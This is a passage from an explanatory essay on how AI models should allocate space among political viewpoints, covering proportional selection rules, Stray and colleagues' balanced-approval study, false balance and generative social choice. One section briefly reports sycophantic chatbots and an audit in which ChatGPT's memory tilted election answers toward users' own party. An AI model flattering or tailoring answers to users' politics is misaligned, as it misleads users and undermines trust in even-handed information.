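With two or four places, A is not large enough to be entitled to more than half the slate, and C is too small to be entitled to a place. With six places, C is large enough to fill a quota but gets no place, so the slate fails even justified representation (JR).

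A simple formula covers the general case. If the number of places *k* is even and each side gets half of them, a larger side with a share *s* of the participants gets *k*/2 places and is owed *sk*, rounded down. When every participant approves only their own group's statements, the equal split satisfies EJR and core stability exactly when

*s* < 1/2 + 1/*k*,

provided that every group outside the two sides is smaller than a quota. With two places, this allows any majority short of unanimity. With four places the larger side must have less than 75% of the participants, and with ten places less than 60%.

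The formula gives some support to current practice. An assistant that gives one sentence to each side of a question meets all of these conditions, as long as no other group amounts to half the population. But such a short answer would meet them even if 95 people held one view and five held the other, because the conditions protect groups from getting too little space but don't stop a small group from getting too much. The conditions therefore can't rule out false balance in a very short answer, though equal space is harder to defend as proportional in a longer one.

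Counting words makes the test stricter. Suppose an answer is limited to 100 words and gives each side 50. Under the approach of Boehmer and colleagues, the 60 members of A can claim 60 words and the 18 members of C can claim 18. If C has a statement of 18 words or fewer, its members have a valid complaint, and the answer fails the word-count version of JR.

The choice of sides matters as much as how the slate is split between them. If the assistant took A and C as the two sides, a slate of five would fail JR because it would leave out B, whose 22 members are enough to fill a quota. The equal-depth rule doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after someone has chosen the sides. Journalists and party leaders often make that choice, and a model may copy it from its training data.

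Designers could instead give equal space to all three groups, which is one way to read the Department of Energy's ban on disfavouring any viewpoint. With three places, each group would get one, and the slate would satisfy all the conditions in the table. With six places, each group would get two. The slate would then satisfy JR, because everyone would approve something on it, but it would fail PJR and EJR, which entitle A to three places.

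## The case for answers both sides approve

An answer can cover both sides in equal depth and still leave readers on one side feeling that their view got the weaker arguments. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed asking the readers. He defines a neutral answer as one that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, with that percentage as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval. It is a numerical version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors aim for a text that all the main parties to a dispute accept as an accurate account of their views.

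In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues made the definition precise and tested it on 7,434 people in the United States.

### Maximum equal approval

For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the two sides' approval scores. A score can be the share of a side that approves of the answer or the side's average rating of it. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer raises one side's score without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest imbalance *f*(*s*₁, *s*₂). The simplest choice of *f* is the gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

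Here are invented scores for five answers about conscription:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for conscription | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | yes |
| Mostly for, with one objection | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.17 | yes |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | yes |
| Says only that the question is complex | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | no |
| Argues against conscription | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.52 | yes |

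The evasive answer has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the answer that gives each side a paragraph. The two-paragraph answer has the smallest gap of the answers on the frontier, so it is chosen.

Other choices of *f* include the ratio of the two scores and the lower of the two, which should then be as high as possible. In theory, the choice makes no difference if the frontier is continuous and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does. The frontier then crosses the line *s*₁ = *s*₂ exactly once, and every version of *f* gives that point.

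In practice researchers can test only a few answers, and the versions can then pick different ones. Suppose the two-paragraph answer did not exist and another answer scored 0.53 with supporters and 0.56 with opponents. It would be on the frontier and have the smallest gap. Yet the "mostly for" answer would score 0.19 higher with supporters and only 0.01 lower with opponents. Maximising the lower score picks "mostly for", which seems the better choice here.

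### Why approval should be equal

Stray and colleagues include both sides' arguments because John Stuart Mill held that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". They base the case for equality on John Rawls's view that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society. Someone who didn't know which side of the conscription debate they would be on would have no reason to slant the answer towards either.

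They also argue, drawing on conflict mediation, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep people on both sides trusting the same source of information. Stray quotes a mediator who describes the job as "multi-partial", or favouring everyone equally, which doesn't require thinking that everyone is equally right. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral assistant should leave opinions unchanged, because such an assistant would have to hide any argument good enough to change someone's mind.

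*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003), one of the works they cite on trust in mediators, argues against them. It models a mediator who warns one party that its opponent is ready to fight. A mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a motive to give that warning even when it is false, so the party has no reason to believe it. The party would believe a mediator who shared its interests. In 1999, for instance, the Serbian government accepted NATO's terms after an envoy from Russia, which sympathized with Serbia, warned it to take the possibility of a NATO ground attack seriously. An assistant with no stake in whether its users reach a settlement lacks this motive to mislead. Still, an even-handed text may not be enough to earn people's trust if that trust depends on what they think the source wants.

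### How the study worked

Stray and colleagues chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, carbon taxes and school vouchers. For each issue they used one survey question to define the sides and took ten prompts from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. They then generated eight answers to each of the 200 prompts, or 1,600 in all, with a target of about 150 words:

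- the default answers of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick;
- two one-sided answers by GPT-5.4, one arguing for each side;
- a balanced answer by GPT-5.4, with a paragraph of the same length for each side between a short opening and closing.

Each participant stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

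For each kind of answer, the table gives the average score on the approval statement and the share of issues on which that answer was on the frontier or was the most equal answer on it. A score of 0.68 is an average rating between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75), and doesn't mean that 68% of people approved.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Most equal |
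|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

### What the ratings show

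The balanced answers did best by the study's definition. Their average scores with the two sides differed by only 0.01, and they were the most equal answers on the frontier for 12 of the 20 issues. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

The averages are more reliable than the results for single issues. Each kind of answer had about 186 readings per issue, or about 93 per side if the sides were equally large, so the difference in how equal two similar answers came out could be due to chance. The frontier also covers only the eight kinds of answer in the study, and a better-written answer might please both sides more than any of them.

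On average, the two sides approved of Grok's default answers almost as equally as they did of the balanced ones. But Grok's answers reached the frontier on only one issue, because there was usually another answer that both sides liked more. Larger gaps on individual issues also cancel out in the average, since Grok's answers did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation.

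Liberals liked the default answers of the other four models more than conservatives did. The gap was widest for GPT, whose default answers liberals rated only 0.03 below answers written to argue the liberal side. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports similar findings from earlier research, in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant and made users more satisfied.

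Each side rated a balanced answer about 0.06 lower than an answer that took its side, a drop of less than 10%. The size of the drop matters commercially because a large one could drive people to assistants that agree with them. On some issues it was much larger: 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2% on average, so some people evidently consider an answer fair and still like it less.

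### One answer compared with a slate

Maximum equal approval is based on readers' approval of the whole answer, including its tone and the space it gives each view, while committee selection is based only on approval of the statements that go into it. A statement that a participant rejects adds nothing to their count on a slate, but readers of a whole answer can rate it lower for what it says on behalf of the other side, as conservatives did on abortion.

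The drawback is that an average can hide a dissatisfied group. In the running example, suppose 40 of the 60 members of A approve an answer. If the other 20 agree with nothing in it and all support the same statement that it leaves out, they fill a quota, and the answer fails justified representation (JR) even if the two sides approve of it equally.

According to *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026), Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) also picks Pareto optimal slates, meaning that no other slate gives one participant more approved statements without giving another fewer. But this comparison is between individual participants, while the frontier in the study compares the averages of two sides.

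As with the equal-depth rule, someone must therefore name the sides first, and any group they leave out, such as C, has no score of its own. The definition can cover more than two groups, though Stray suspects that three to five may be the most anyone can practically consider. The wording of the survey question can also exclude a position. On guns, participants had to choose between stricter controls and broad Second Amendment rights, so the mixed position that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found could not count as a side.

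Defining sides issue by issue is still better than dividing everyone into liberals and conservatives. Most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the usual left–right divide. Stray and colleagues also suggest finding the sides by clustering people's opinions.

Earlier work on consensus statements did not group people into sides. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a model that predicts how much each person in a group would agree with a text, then combines the predictions with a formula whose one adjustable setting ranges from taking the average to counting only the person who agrees least. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) also judges a statement by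 its least satisfied participant. Taking the average favours A, the largest group, while counting only the minimum lets one person who can't be satisfied decide the result. Averaging within sides and then balancing between them avoids both problems, provided the sides are the right ones.

### Whether the size of a side should count

A side's size has no effect on its score. If the 60 members of A support conscription and the 22 members of B oppose it, each opponent has 2.7 times as much influence on the result as each supporter. Stray and colleagues welcome this because smaller groups often have less power. They make the same point in reply to critics who say that treating unequal groups alike preserves the status quo, and add that people often dispute which side is more powerful.

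The argument from Rawls is less decisive when the sides differ in size. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these 82 people would have an average approval of 0.68 for the answer that argues for conscription and 0.65 for the balanced, two-paragraph answer. They would choose the balanced answer only if they cared more about avoiding a bad result than about the average, as Rawls thought they should.

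Designers who want size to count can change *f*, for example to make approval proportional to the number of people on each side. The supporters' score should then be 2.7 times the opponents' score. The answer arguing for conscription comes closest, at 2.3 times. A proportional slate of five would treat the opponents better, since it would include at least one of their statements. Proportional approval is a poor substitute for proportional space because its target requires the smaller side to be less satisfied.

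### What approval can measure

A high neutrality rating from one side is weak evidence that an answer is neutral, because people's ratings of bias partly reflect whether they agree with what they read. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants called an AI objective or unbiased about equally often whether it was sycophantic (7% of their comments) or not (8%).

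Requiring both sides to approve the same answer is a good safeguard, because an answer that flatters one side loses approval from the other. It stops working if each user gets a different answer. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 ChatGPT users asked election questions in their own accounts, with the assistant's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, apparently by changing what they emphasised. This shift is very small, but nobody from the other party would normally see the answer and object.

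If both sides overlook an omission, neither will object to it, but experts may notice it. *NewsBench* (2026) tests neutrality with rules that experts based on the norms of journalism, government and political institutions. If an answer fails, a second set of rules covers signs of which way it slants, such as a loaded premise, an omission or a selective refusal. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses similar rules to give a yes-or-no verdict on "approximate neutrality", arguing that no single scale can define neutrality. Both papers acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. An expert's verdict also cannot establish whether the people whose view is described would recognise it as their own.

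### Questions without two sides

One participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers objected that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare. Participants strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers they read, and 10% of their comments on those disliked answers mentioned false balance. For default answers the figures were 7% and 6%, so the complaint came up in about 0.4% of readings for both kinds of answer. But the study deliberately used disputes about values on which the public is divided, where false balance is least likely to be a problem.

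Stricter rules might lead an AI to avoid contentious issues. *AI's Political Architecture* recalls the Fairness Doctrine, the American policy on balanced broadcasting that regulators repealed in 1987. Critics said it led networks to avoid such issues for fear of having to give time to everyone. An approval test discourages this evasion because an empty answer tends to lose to one that both sides prefer. But the test does not prevent an AI from treating a baseless claim as equal to a well-supported one. *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that an AI should represent all sides of a contested issue but be decisive when the evidence is overwhelming.

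Stray mostly accepts this for settled facts. He thinks constant hedging about the shape of the earth would be tiresome, but he would include the best arguments for a flat earth if the user believed in one or if an important policy depended on the question. He hopes the case for a round earth would then prove more convincing.

Many policy disputes involve both facts and values, and in these disputes equal approval can conflict with accuracy. An answer about a carbon tax can treat climate change as established and still give the arguments for and against the tax. If some opponents of the tax deny that the climate is changing, they may rate the answer lower, and a vaguer sentence about the climate could make the two sides' ratings more equal. Stray and colleagues expect readers to object to misleading claims strongly enough to make answers more accurate, but they have not tested this. Developers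 who train a model for equal approval would therefore need to check its accuracy separately.

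## Whether popularity should decide a viewpoint's place

Proportional conditions give a viewpoint places in proportion to how many people hold it, while coverage and balance mostly ignore its popularity. The choice matters most to small groups, because a proportional slate can leave out their views entirely.

### Groups that fall short of the quota

With four places instead of five, the quota in the running example rises from 20 to 25. Suppose the 60 members of A support conscription, while the 22 members of B and the 18 members of C oppose it for different reasons. A slate of four A-statements is then core-stable, although 40 of the 100 participants approve none of its statements. B and C are each too small to claim one place, which takes 25 supporters. They could jointly propose one statement each, but that would take 50 supporters and they have only 40. The slate also satisfies balanced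 justified representation (BJR), because only groups of at least 25 can complain.

The opponents go unrepresented because they disagree with each other. If all 40 also approved the same general statement against conscription, they would exceed the quota, and the four A-statements would fail justified representation (JR). As it is, a reader of the four A-statements would not learn that anyone opposes conscription.

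An even larger share of people can go unrepresented. Suppose there are four groups of 28, 24, 24 and 24 people, and each person approves only their own group's statements. A slate that gives all four places to the largest group's statements is core-stable, although 72% of participants approve nothing on it. With *k* places, the excluded share can approach (*k* − 1)/*k*.

Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) would choose neither of these slates. It would give each group one place in the example with four groups, and it would pick three A-statements and one B-statement in the running example. The conditions set only a minimum, so a developer who promises core-stable slates promises nothing to groups below the quota. Even PAV leaves out C when there are four places.

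In a similar case, Kraiczy and colleagues asked 310 simulated Americans whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors, even if this slightly reduced returns. About 80% agreed. With four places available, only a group making up at least a quarter of the pool was guaranteed representation, so the roughly 20% who disagreed were not guaranteed a place.

Two simpler selection methods did include people who disagreed. One picked four people at random, and the other used k-means to sort the predicted responses into four clusters and picked the person nearest the centre of each. Both slates failed the proportionality test because they underrepresented the large group that agreed. The test is a version of PJR+ that measures how close each response is to people's own views. A slate with one dissenter could still pass if the other three responses represented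 the majority well, because four fifths of the pool can claim only three of the four places.

### Evidence that equal space misleads

The main argument for allocating space by popularity is that readers assume the viewpoints presented reflect how opinion is divided. In the nine-to-one example, equal space makes a lone dissenter look like half the population. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this effect with real expert opinions. About 400 people each saw a statement on economic policy and a table showing what percentage of a panel of economists agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some also read one comment from an economist on each side.

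The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the four statements: 93% agreed that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules (2% disagreed), and 86% agreed that higher taxi fares at busy times benefit consumers (4% disagreed). For these two statements, people who read the comments thought the economists agreed less, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the other two statements, on which the panel was divided.

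Everyone in the experiment had the exact percentages, and perceived agreement was about the same whether the table came before or after the comments. This is a problem for designers who give each view equal space and hope to correct the resulting distortion by printing the level of support beside each one. Koehler notes that such information reduced the distortion in earlier studies, but it evidently doesn't remove it.

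The comments had a modest effect. When Koehler asked people how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the comments did not reliably change how well people distinguished the near-unanimous statements from the divided ones. The comments seem to have changed people's general impression of the panel more than their numerical estimates. In three similar experiments with film reviews, showing people one very positive and one very negative excerpt made it harder for them to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations and was largest when people had to rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it.

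These experiments were about expert opinion, on subjects where few readers had strong views. An answer about conscription describes what the public thinks, and many of its readers will already have an opinion. Research on vox pops, the short interviews with passers-by in news reports, suggests that the problem extends to public opinion, because vox pops usually influence audiences' impressions of what the public thinks more than statistics do.

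### Mill's case for the minority

Critics of judging viewpoints by popularity reply that having many supporters doesn't make an argument better. If one person in a hundred notices that a conscription plan would leave hospitals short of nurses, the point is as strong as if 50 had noticed it.

John Stuart Mill argued in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), that popular opinions on subjects people cannot directly observe are often true but "seldom or never the whole truth", and that unpopular opinions often supply the missing part. His example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked civilisation in the eighteenth century, when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill thought the prevailing opinion was closer to the truth than Rousseau's, but that Rousseau's contained the truths it lacked.

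On open practical questions, such as how to weigh property against equality, Mill held that the minority opinion has the better claim to be "encouraged and countenanced", because it represents interests in danger of getting less than their share. His view goes further than coverage, which would give both opinions the same claim.

Mill reasoned differently about seats in parliament. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that a democracy should represent every section of the voters "not disproportionately, but proportionately". He supported Thomas Hare's plan to give a representative to every minority of at least *n*/*k* voters, a threshold that voting theorists now call the Hare quota. His two positions are consistent because a parliament decides by counting votes, whereas people in a discussion need only hear each relevant argument. A slate of viewpoints makes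 no decisions, so in this respect it is more like a discussion.

Still, Mill's argument gives little help in choosing viewpoints when an answer has room for only a few. There are far more rare opinions than an answer can include, and being rare does not make an opinion worth hearing. The argument also works best for readers who already know the popular view, and someone who asks an assistant about a debate in another country may not know it.

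### Opinion, judgement and fact

The two sides disagree partly because they have different questions in mind. A proportional slate suits a question about opinion, such as "What do people here think about conscription?", because the reader wants to know how common each view is. Percentages make the answer more precise and can include groups too small to get a place on the slate.

Coverage suits a question about what to think or do, such as "Should we have conscription?", better than proportional representation does, because the reader needs the relevant considerations, and each argument only needs to appear once. Popularity can still be relevant, since a government may struggle to enforce conscription if most people reject it, and their wishes may count as a reason against it. These are reasons to report how much support each position has, but not to leave out an argument.

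*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* proposes that models should act as "faithful mirrors of society" on questions about what ought to be done. This would make it harder for a developer to steer users with a hand-picked list of arguments. However, a user who asked what to do may take the most common view as a recommendation, when it only shows what people think. Telling the user who was consulted makes the answer easier to interpret, but it doesn't restore an argument that was left out.

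On a question of fact, such as whether military service reduces people's later earnings, the space each answer gets should depend on the evidence. The number of ordinary people who believe something is weak evidence that it is true. Experts have examined the evidence, so their agreement is more informative, especially if they reached their conclusions independently. Koehler describes weight-of-evidence reporting, a journalistic practice based on this idea, in which reporters include opposing views but tell the audience where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies.

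Many political prompts combine these questions. An assistant can answer the prompt about conscription by giving the evidence on earnings, then the arguments for and against, and then a summary of how opinion divides. It could use a different standard for each part, which a single slate for all three would not allow.

### Who counts, how many places, and what is one view

Designers who want a proportional slate still have to choose a reference population, the slate's length and a way of distinguishing viewpoints. The fairness conditions apply only after these choices are made, but each choice can determine whether a group gets a place.

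Suppose 40 of the 100 participants are young enough to be called up, and 14 of them belong to A, 16 to B and 10 to C. If only these 40 count, the quota for four places is ten, so each group can claim one place. C could not claim a place when all 100 counted. For a question about opinion, the wording often determines which population to count, as when a user asks what Canadians think. For a question about what to do, there is a good case for consulting the people who would bear the consequences, but also the taxpayers who would fund the policy. *For Questions of Ought* suggests letting users adjust the population. This takes the choice away from the developer, but some users will probably choose people who agree with them.

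Sampling adds some chance to the result. If 24% of a population holds a view and the quota is 25%, the view will reach the quota in roughly a quarter of random samples of 1,000 people. With a sharp threshold, the result can therefore differ between samples even when opinion has not changed.

The length of the slate has a similar effect. The table shows how many places each group in the running example can claim under the ordinary quota and under the slightly smaller Droop quota, *n*/(*k* + 1), which a group must exceed.

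| Places | Quota | Guaranteed places | Droop quota | Guaranteed places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33⅓ | 1 A | 25 | 2 A |
| 4 | 25 | 2 A | 20 | 2 A, 1 B |
| 5 | 20 | 3 A, 1 B | 16⅔ | 3 A, 1 B, 1 C |
| 6 | 16⅔ | 3 A, 1 B, 1 C | 14²⁄₇ | 4 A, 1 B, 1 C |

The Droop quota leaves fewer places open, and with five places it requires exactly the slate that PAV picks. Kraiczy and colleagues let the designer choose the number of places because the right number depends on the application. Designers should at least set this number before they see the opinions. Otherwise they could choose four places instead of five just to remove B's claim under the ordinary quota.

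How a viewpoint is defined can matter even more. Suppose A's members support conscription for three different reasons, 20 people for each, and approve only statements that give their own reason. With four places, no group now reaches the quota of 25, so every slate is core-stable, including one of four C-statements, where 82 people approve nothing. Dividing a group more finely can therefore weaken its claim under proportional conditions, but it increases the group's influence under coverage.

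No level of detail is neutral. Grouping people by their votes, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did, prevents researchers from choosing groups to suit themselves, but a clear statistical division may not be the one that matters to a reader. Designers could test several populations, lengths and levels of detail, and treat a view's exclusion as doubtful if it depends on a particular choice among them.

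### Gaining places by hiding agreement

Counting approvals also gives people a reason to misreport them. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, gives an example with five participants and three places. Three participants approve *a*, *b* and *c*, and the other two approve *a*, *b* and *d*. PAV picks *a*, *b* and *c*. If one of those two pretends to approve only *d*, PAV instead picks *a*, *b* and *d*, which scores 7.33 points against 7 for the original slate. That participant then gets all three of the options they actually approve. This is a form of free riding, because it relies on other people to support *a* and *b*.

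Switching to another proportional rule doesn't solve the problem. Peters proved that if there are at least three places, more statements than places, and a number of participants divisible by *k*, no rule can guarantee all of the following:

- If any two participants have either identical ballots or no approved statement in common, and a full quota approves only one particular statement, that statement gets a place.
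- Nobody can leave approvals off their ballot and thereby keep every approved statement they already had on the slate and gain another.
- No place goes to a statement that nobody approves, as long as there are enough others to fill the slate.

A computer search found the basis of the proof, which involves three participants, three places and four statements. Suppose one participant approves *a* and *b*, a second approves only *c*, and a third approves only *d*. The slate must include *c* and *d*, and by symmetry we can assume that *a* takes the remaining place. If the second participant also approves *a*, the slate must stay the same, because otherwise that participant could hide their approval of *a* and get both *a* and *c*. Similar steps lead to a set of ballots on which the third participant would gain by hiding an approval, so no such rule can exist.

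Picking the statements with the most approvals avoids this kind of manipulation, but in the running example it gives every place to A. Requiring coverage instead of proportionality doesn't remove the risk of manipulation, because Peters's theorem still holds if its first requirement is replaced with one that gives each party a place whenever the ballots divide people into no more than *k* separate parties.

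A weaker protection is possible. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, studied elections in which voters approve whole parties. They required only that voters who approve none of the elected parties, and so have the most reason to complain, cannot gain by misreporting. Most common rules fail even this test. Among rules that, like PAV, score a committee by how many approved members each voter gets, only Chamberlin–Courant approval voting passes. That rule maximises the number of people with at least one approved representative but, like weighted coverage, does not account for large groups' claims to more than one place.

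How much this matters for an assistant depends on where the approvals come from. People who answered a general survey years ago could hardly have planned their replies to influence a particular slate. But on a public consultation platform, a campaign could tell its supporters to withhold agreement from popular statements. If enough people had done this in the Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the agreement on insurance might have disappeared from the results. Under PAV, participants never gain by adding false approvals, so the main danger from individual misreporting is that a slate will omit common ground.

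### Reserving a place for every reasonable view

A mixed rule could give every reasonable view one place and divide the rest proportionally. With four places in the running example, A, B and C would each get one. The last would go to A, because under PAV's scoring a second A-statement adds 30 points and a second B-statement only 11. This slate is core-stable, and everyone approves something on it. Including C lowers the PAV score only slightly, from 132 for the best slate to 130.

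The rule works poorly when there are many small views. Suppose again that C consists of six groups of three people, each group with its own view. With ten places, extended justified representation (EJR) entitles A to six and B to two, which leaves two places for six views. Including every view while satisfying EJR takes at least 26 places, 15 for A and five for B, and few readers would want an answer that long.

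Reserving a place for a small view also exaggerates its support. C, with 18% of the participants, would get a quarter of the slate, which is a minor distortion, but a view held by 2% would also get a quarter. Allocating words instead of places would allow finer adjustments. An assistant could reserve a ten-word sentence for each small view in a 100-word answer and divide the remaining words proportionally.

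Designers could also use a lottery. With four places, A's exact share is 2.4 places, B's is 0.88 and C's is 0.72. A would always get at least two places, and the lottery would assign the other two so that each group received its exact share on average. C would then appear in 72% of answers. This removes the sharp threshold, but each reader normally sees only one answer, so more than a quarter of them would see nothing from C.

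The most promising compromise is probably a proportional slate followed by a separate list of less common arguments. The slate would show how opinion divides, and the list would add considerations the slate had no room for. The list would need a clear label, though that may not be enough. Koehler's participants knew that the comments came from opposite sides and how few economists were on one side, but the comments still affected their judgement.

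### Tests that could settle the choice

Researchers could show readers the same set of opinions as an equal-space slate, a proportional slate or a mixed one, with and without percentages. The readers would then estimate how many people hold each view and explain the best arguments against their own position. Proportional slates should produce the most accurate estimates if the case for proportional representation is right, and slates with rare views should produce better explanations if the case for coverage is right.

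Koehler's possible explanations for false balance lead to different predictions. Two opposing comments may make readers think opinion is evenly split. If so, showing comments in proportion to each side's support should correct the impression, and Koehler suggests testing this. Another possibility is that any visible conflict makes readers less certain. In that case, including even one dissenter in a proportional set of comments would make a near-consensus look weaker, and a sentence stating the consensus might work better than any set of comments.

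Mill's claim needs a separate test, because it concerns what readers miss when a slate leaves out small groups. Researchers could take a large public consultation, build a proportional slate from its comments, and ask people on several sides which relevant points appear only in the comments left out. The ratings that Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected don't test this, since they measure whether participants feel represented, not what other readers learn. If the omitted comments mostly repeat points already on the slate, readers lose little when they are excluded. If they often add new points, that would justify reserving places for small groups, even though doing so would make their views look more common than they are.

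## When a language model writes the statements and predicts agreement

Every fairness condition so far depends on knowing which statements people approve, but nobody has voted on a statement that a language model has just written. Fish and colleagues address this with an approach they call generative social choice. They first prove that a selection method is fair if a model answers certain questions about the participants without error, then test how well real models answer them. A guarantee for an actual slate needs both steps. The proof is sound, but the tests provide little evidence about how well models answer these questions for people with uncommon views.

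### The two queries

The discriminative query, Disc(*i*, α), predicts how highly participant *i* would rate statement α. The generative query, Gen(*S*, *r*), writes a new statement for a group *S*. Out of all possible statements, it should return the one whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. If *r* is 1, the statement only needs a high rating from one person. If *r* is the size of the group, the statement must avoid a low rating from anyone. For values in between, the model has to find *r* people with compatible views and write a statement they would all rate highly.

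For the discriminative query, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's written survey answers, along with that person's ratings of other statements and the reasons for those ratings. The model then predicted the person's next rating. They used the average of the possible ratings as the prediction, weighted by the probability the model gave each.

The generative query was harder to get right. When a single prompt contained everyone's opinions, changing *r* made little difference to the result, and Fish and colleagues found that statements for large groups tended to be bland. So they divided the task. A clustering program finds people with similar opinions, the language model writes a statement for each cluster, and the discriminative query picks the statement with the best predicted ratings. Errors in predicting agreement can therefore affect both which statements the process produces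 and who counts as supporting them.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* describes a method that searches over possible continuations as the model writes. Predicted agreement from the least satisfied participant was higher for its statements than for those of earlier systems.

### The selection method step by step

With *n* participants and *k* places, each round fills one place:

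1. The generative query returns the statement whose *n*/*k*-th highest rating among the remaining participants is highest.
2. The statement joins the slate.
3. The discriminative query finds the *n*/*k* remaining participants who rate it highest. The method assigns them to the statement and removes them.

If *n*/*k* is not a whole number, some rounds remove one more person than others.

Suppose there are six participants and three places, so each round removes two people. To keep the example small, only four statements are possible: conscription for defence (*a*), compulsory service with a civilian option (*b*), a volunteer army (*c*), and a platitude about taking defence seriously (*d*). Ratings run from 0 to 6.

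| Participant | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

In the first round, the second-highest ratings are 6 for *a*, 4 for *b*, 5 for *c* and 3 for *d*, so the method picks *a* and removes participants 1 and 2. Among the other four participants, the second-highest ratings are 1, 4, 5 and 3, so it picks *c* and removes participants 5 and 6. Participants 3 and 4 both rate *b* at 4, which beats the alternatives, so the method picks *b* last. Every participant gets a statement they rate 4 or higher. The method never picks the platitude, *d*, although it has the highest average rating of the four statements.

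If both queries are exact, the slate always satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR). If it did not, there would be a group of at least *n*/*k* people who all rate some missing statement at θ or higher but rate their assigned statements below θ. The whole group was still present at the start of the round that removed its first member, so the missing statement had at least *n*/*k* ratings of θ or higher. The generative query returned the statement that did best on this measure, so the winner also had at least *n*/*k* such ratings. The method removed only the people who rated the winner highest, so all of them rated it at θ or higher. They include the group's first member, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group rates their assigned statement below θ.

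The generative query searches all possible statements, so the guarantee covers even objections that nobody has written down.

### How many people the model must read

The proof also assumes that the generative query can take account of every remaining participant, but a model's context window limits how many it can read. Suppose there are 100 participants and five places, and the model can read only 16 people's opinions at a time. All 100 people would approve one popular statement, but every set of 16 also has a statement that only they approve. The model may return one of these narrow statements each time, because it ties with the popular one among the 16 people the model reads. Five narrow statements cover at most 80 people. At least 20 people, a full quota, are left with no statement they approve, although they would all approve the popular one, so the slate fails even justified representation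 (JR).

Fish and colleagues prove that even if each query to the model can cover an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed in the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of participants.

These examples are contrived, because real opinions do not allow a separate statement for every possible set of people. Fish and colleagues measure this complexity with the VC dimension, *d*, from learning theory. Here, *d* is the size of the largest group of people in which every subset could have a statement that its members rate above some level and the rest of the group rates below it. If *d* is finite, the model can read a random sample in each round and still produce a BJR slate with high probability. The sample has to grow with *k*⁴ and *d*, but not with *n*, so in principle the same method works for a town or a whole country.

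### The pilot on chatbot personalisation

The first trial took place on November 1 and 2, 2023, with funding from an OpenAI programme on public input to AI. Fish and colleagues recruited 100 US residents who matched the population on age, gender and race. The participants read three scenarios, such as whether a chatbot should favour news outlets that share the user's politics. They then wrote about how far chatbots should adapt to their users and rated six example statements. From these answers, the method produced five statements about the most important rule for personalisation:

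1. Users should control how much personalisation there is and what data they supply.
2. Users should always be able to choose whether the chatbot remembers their data.
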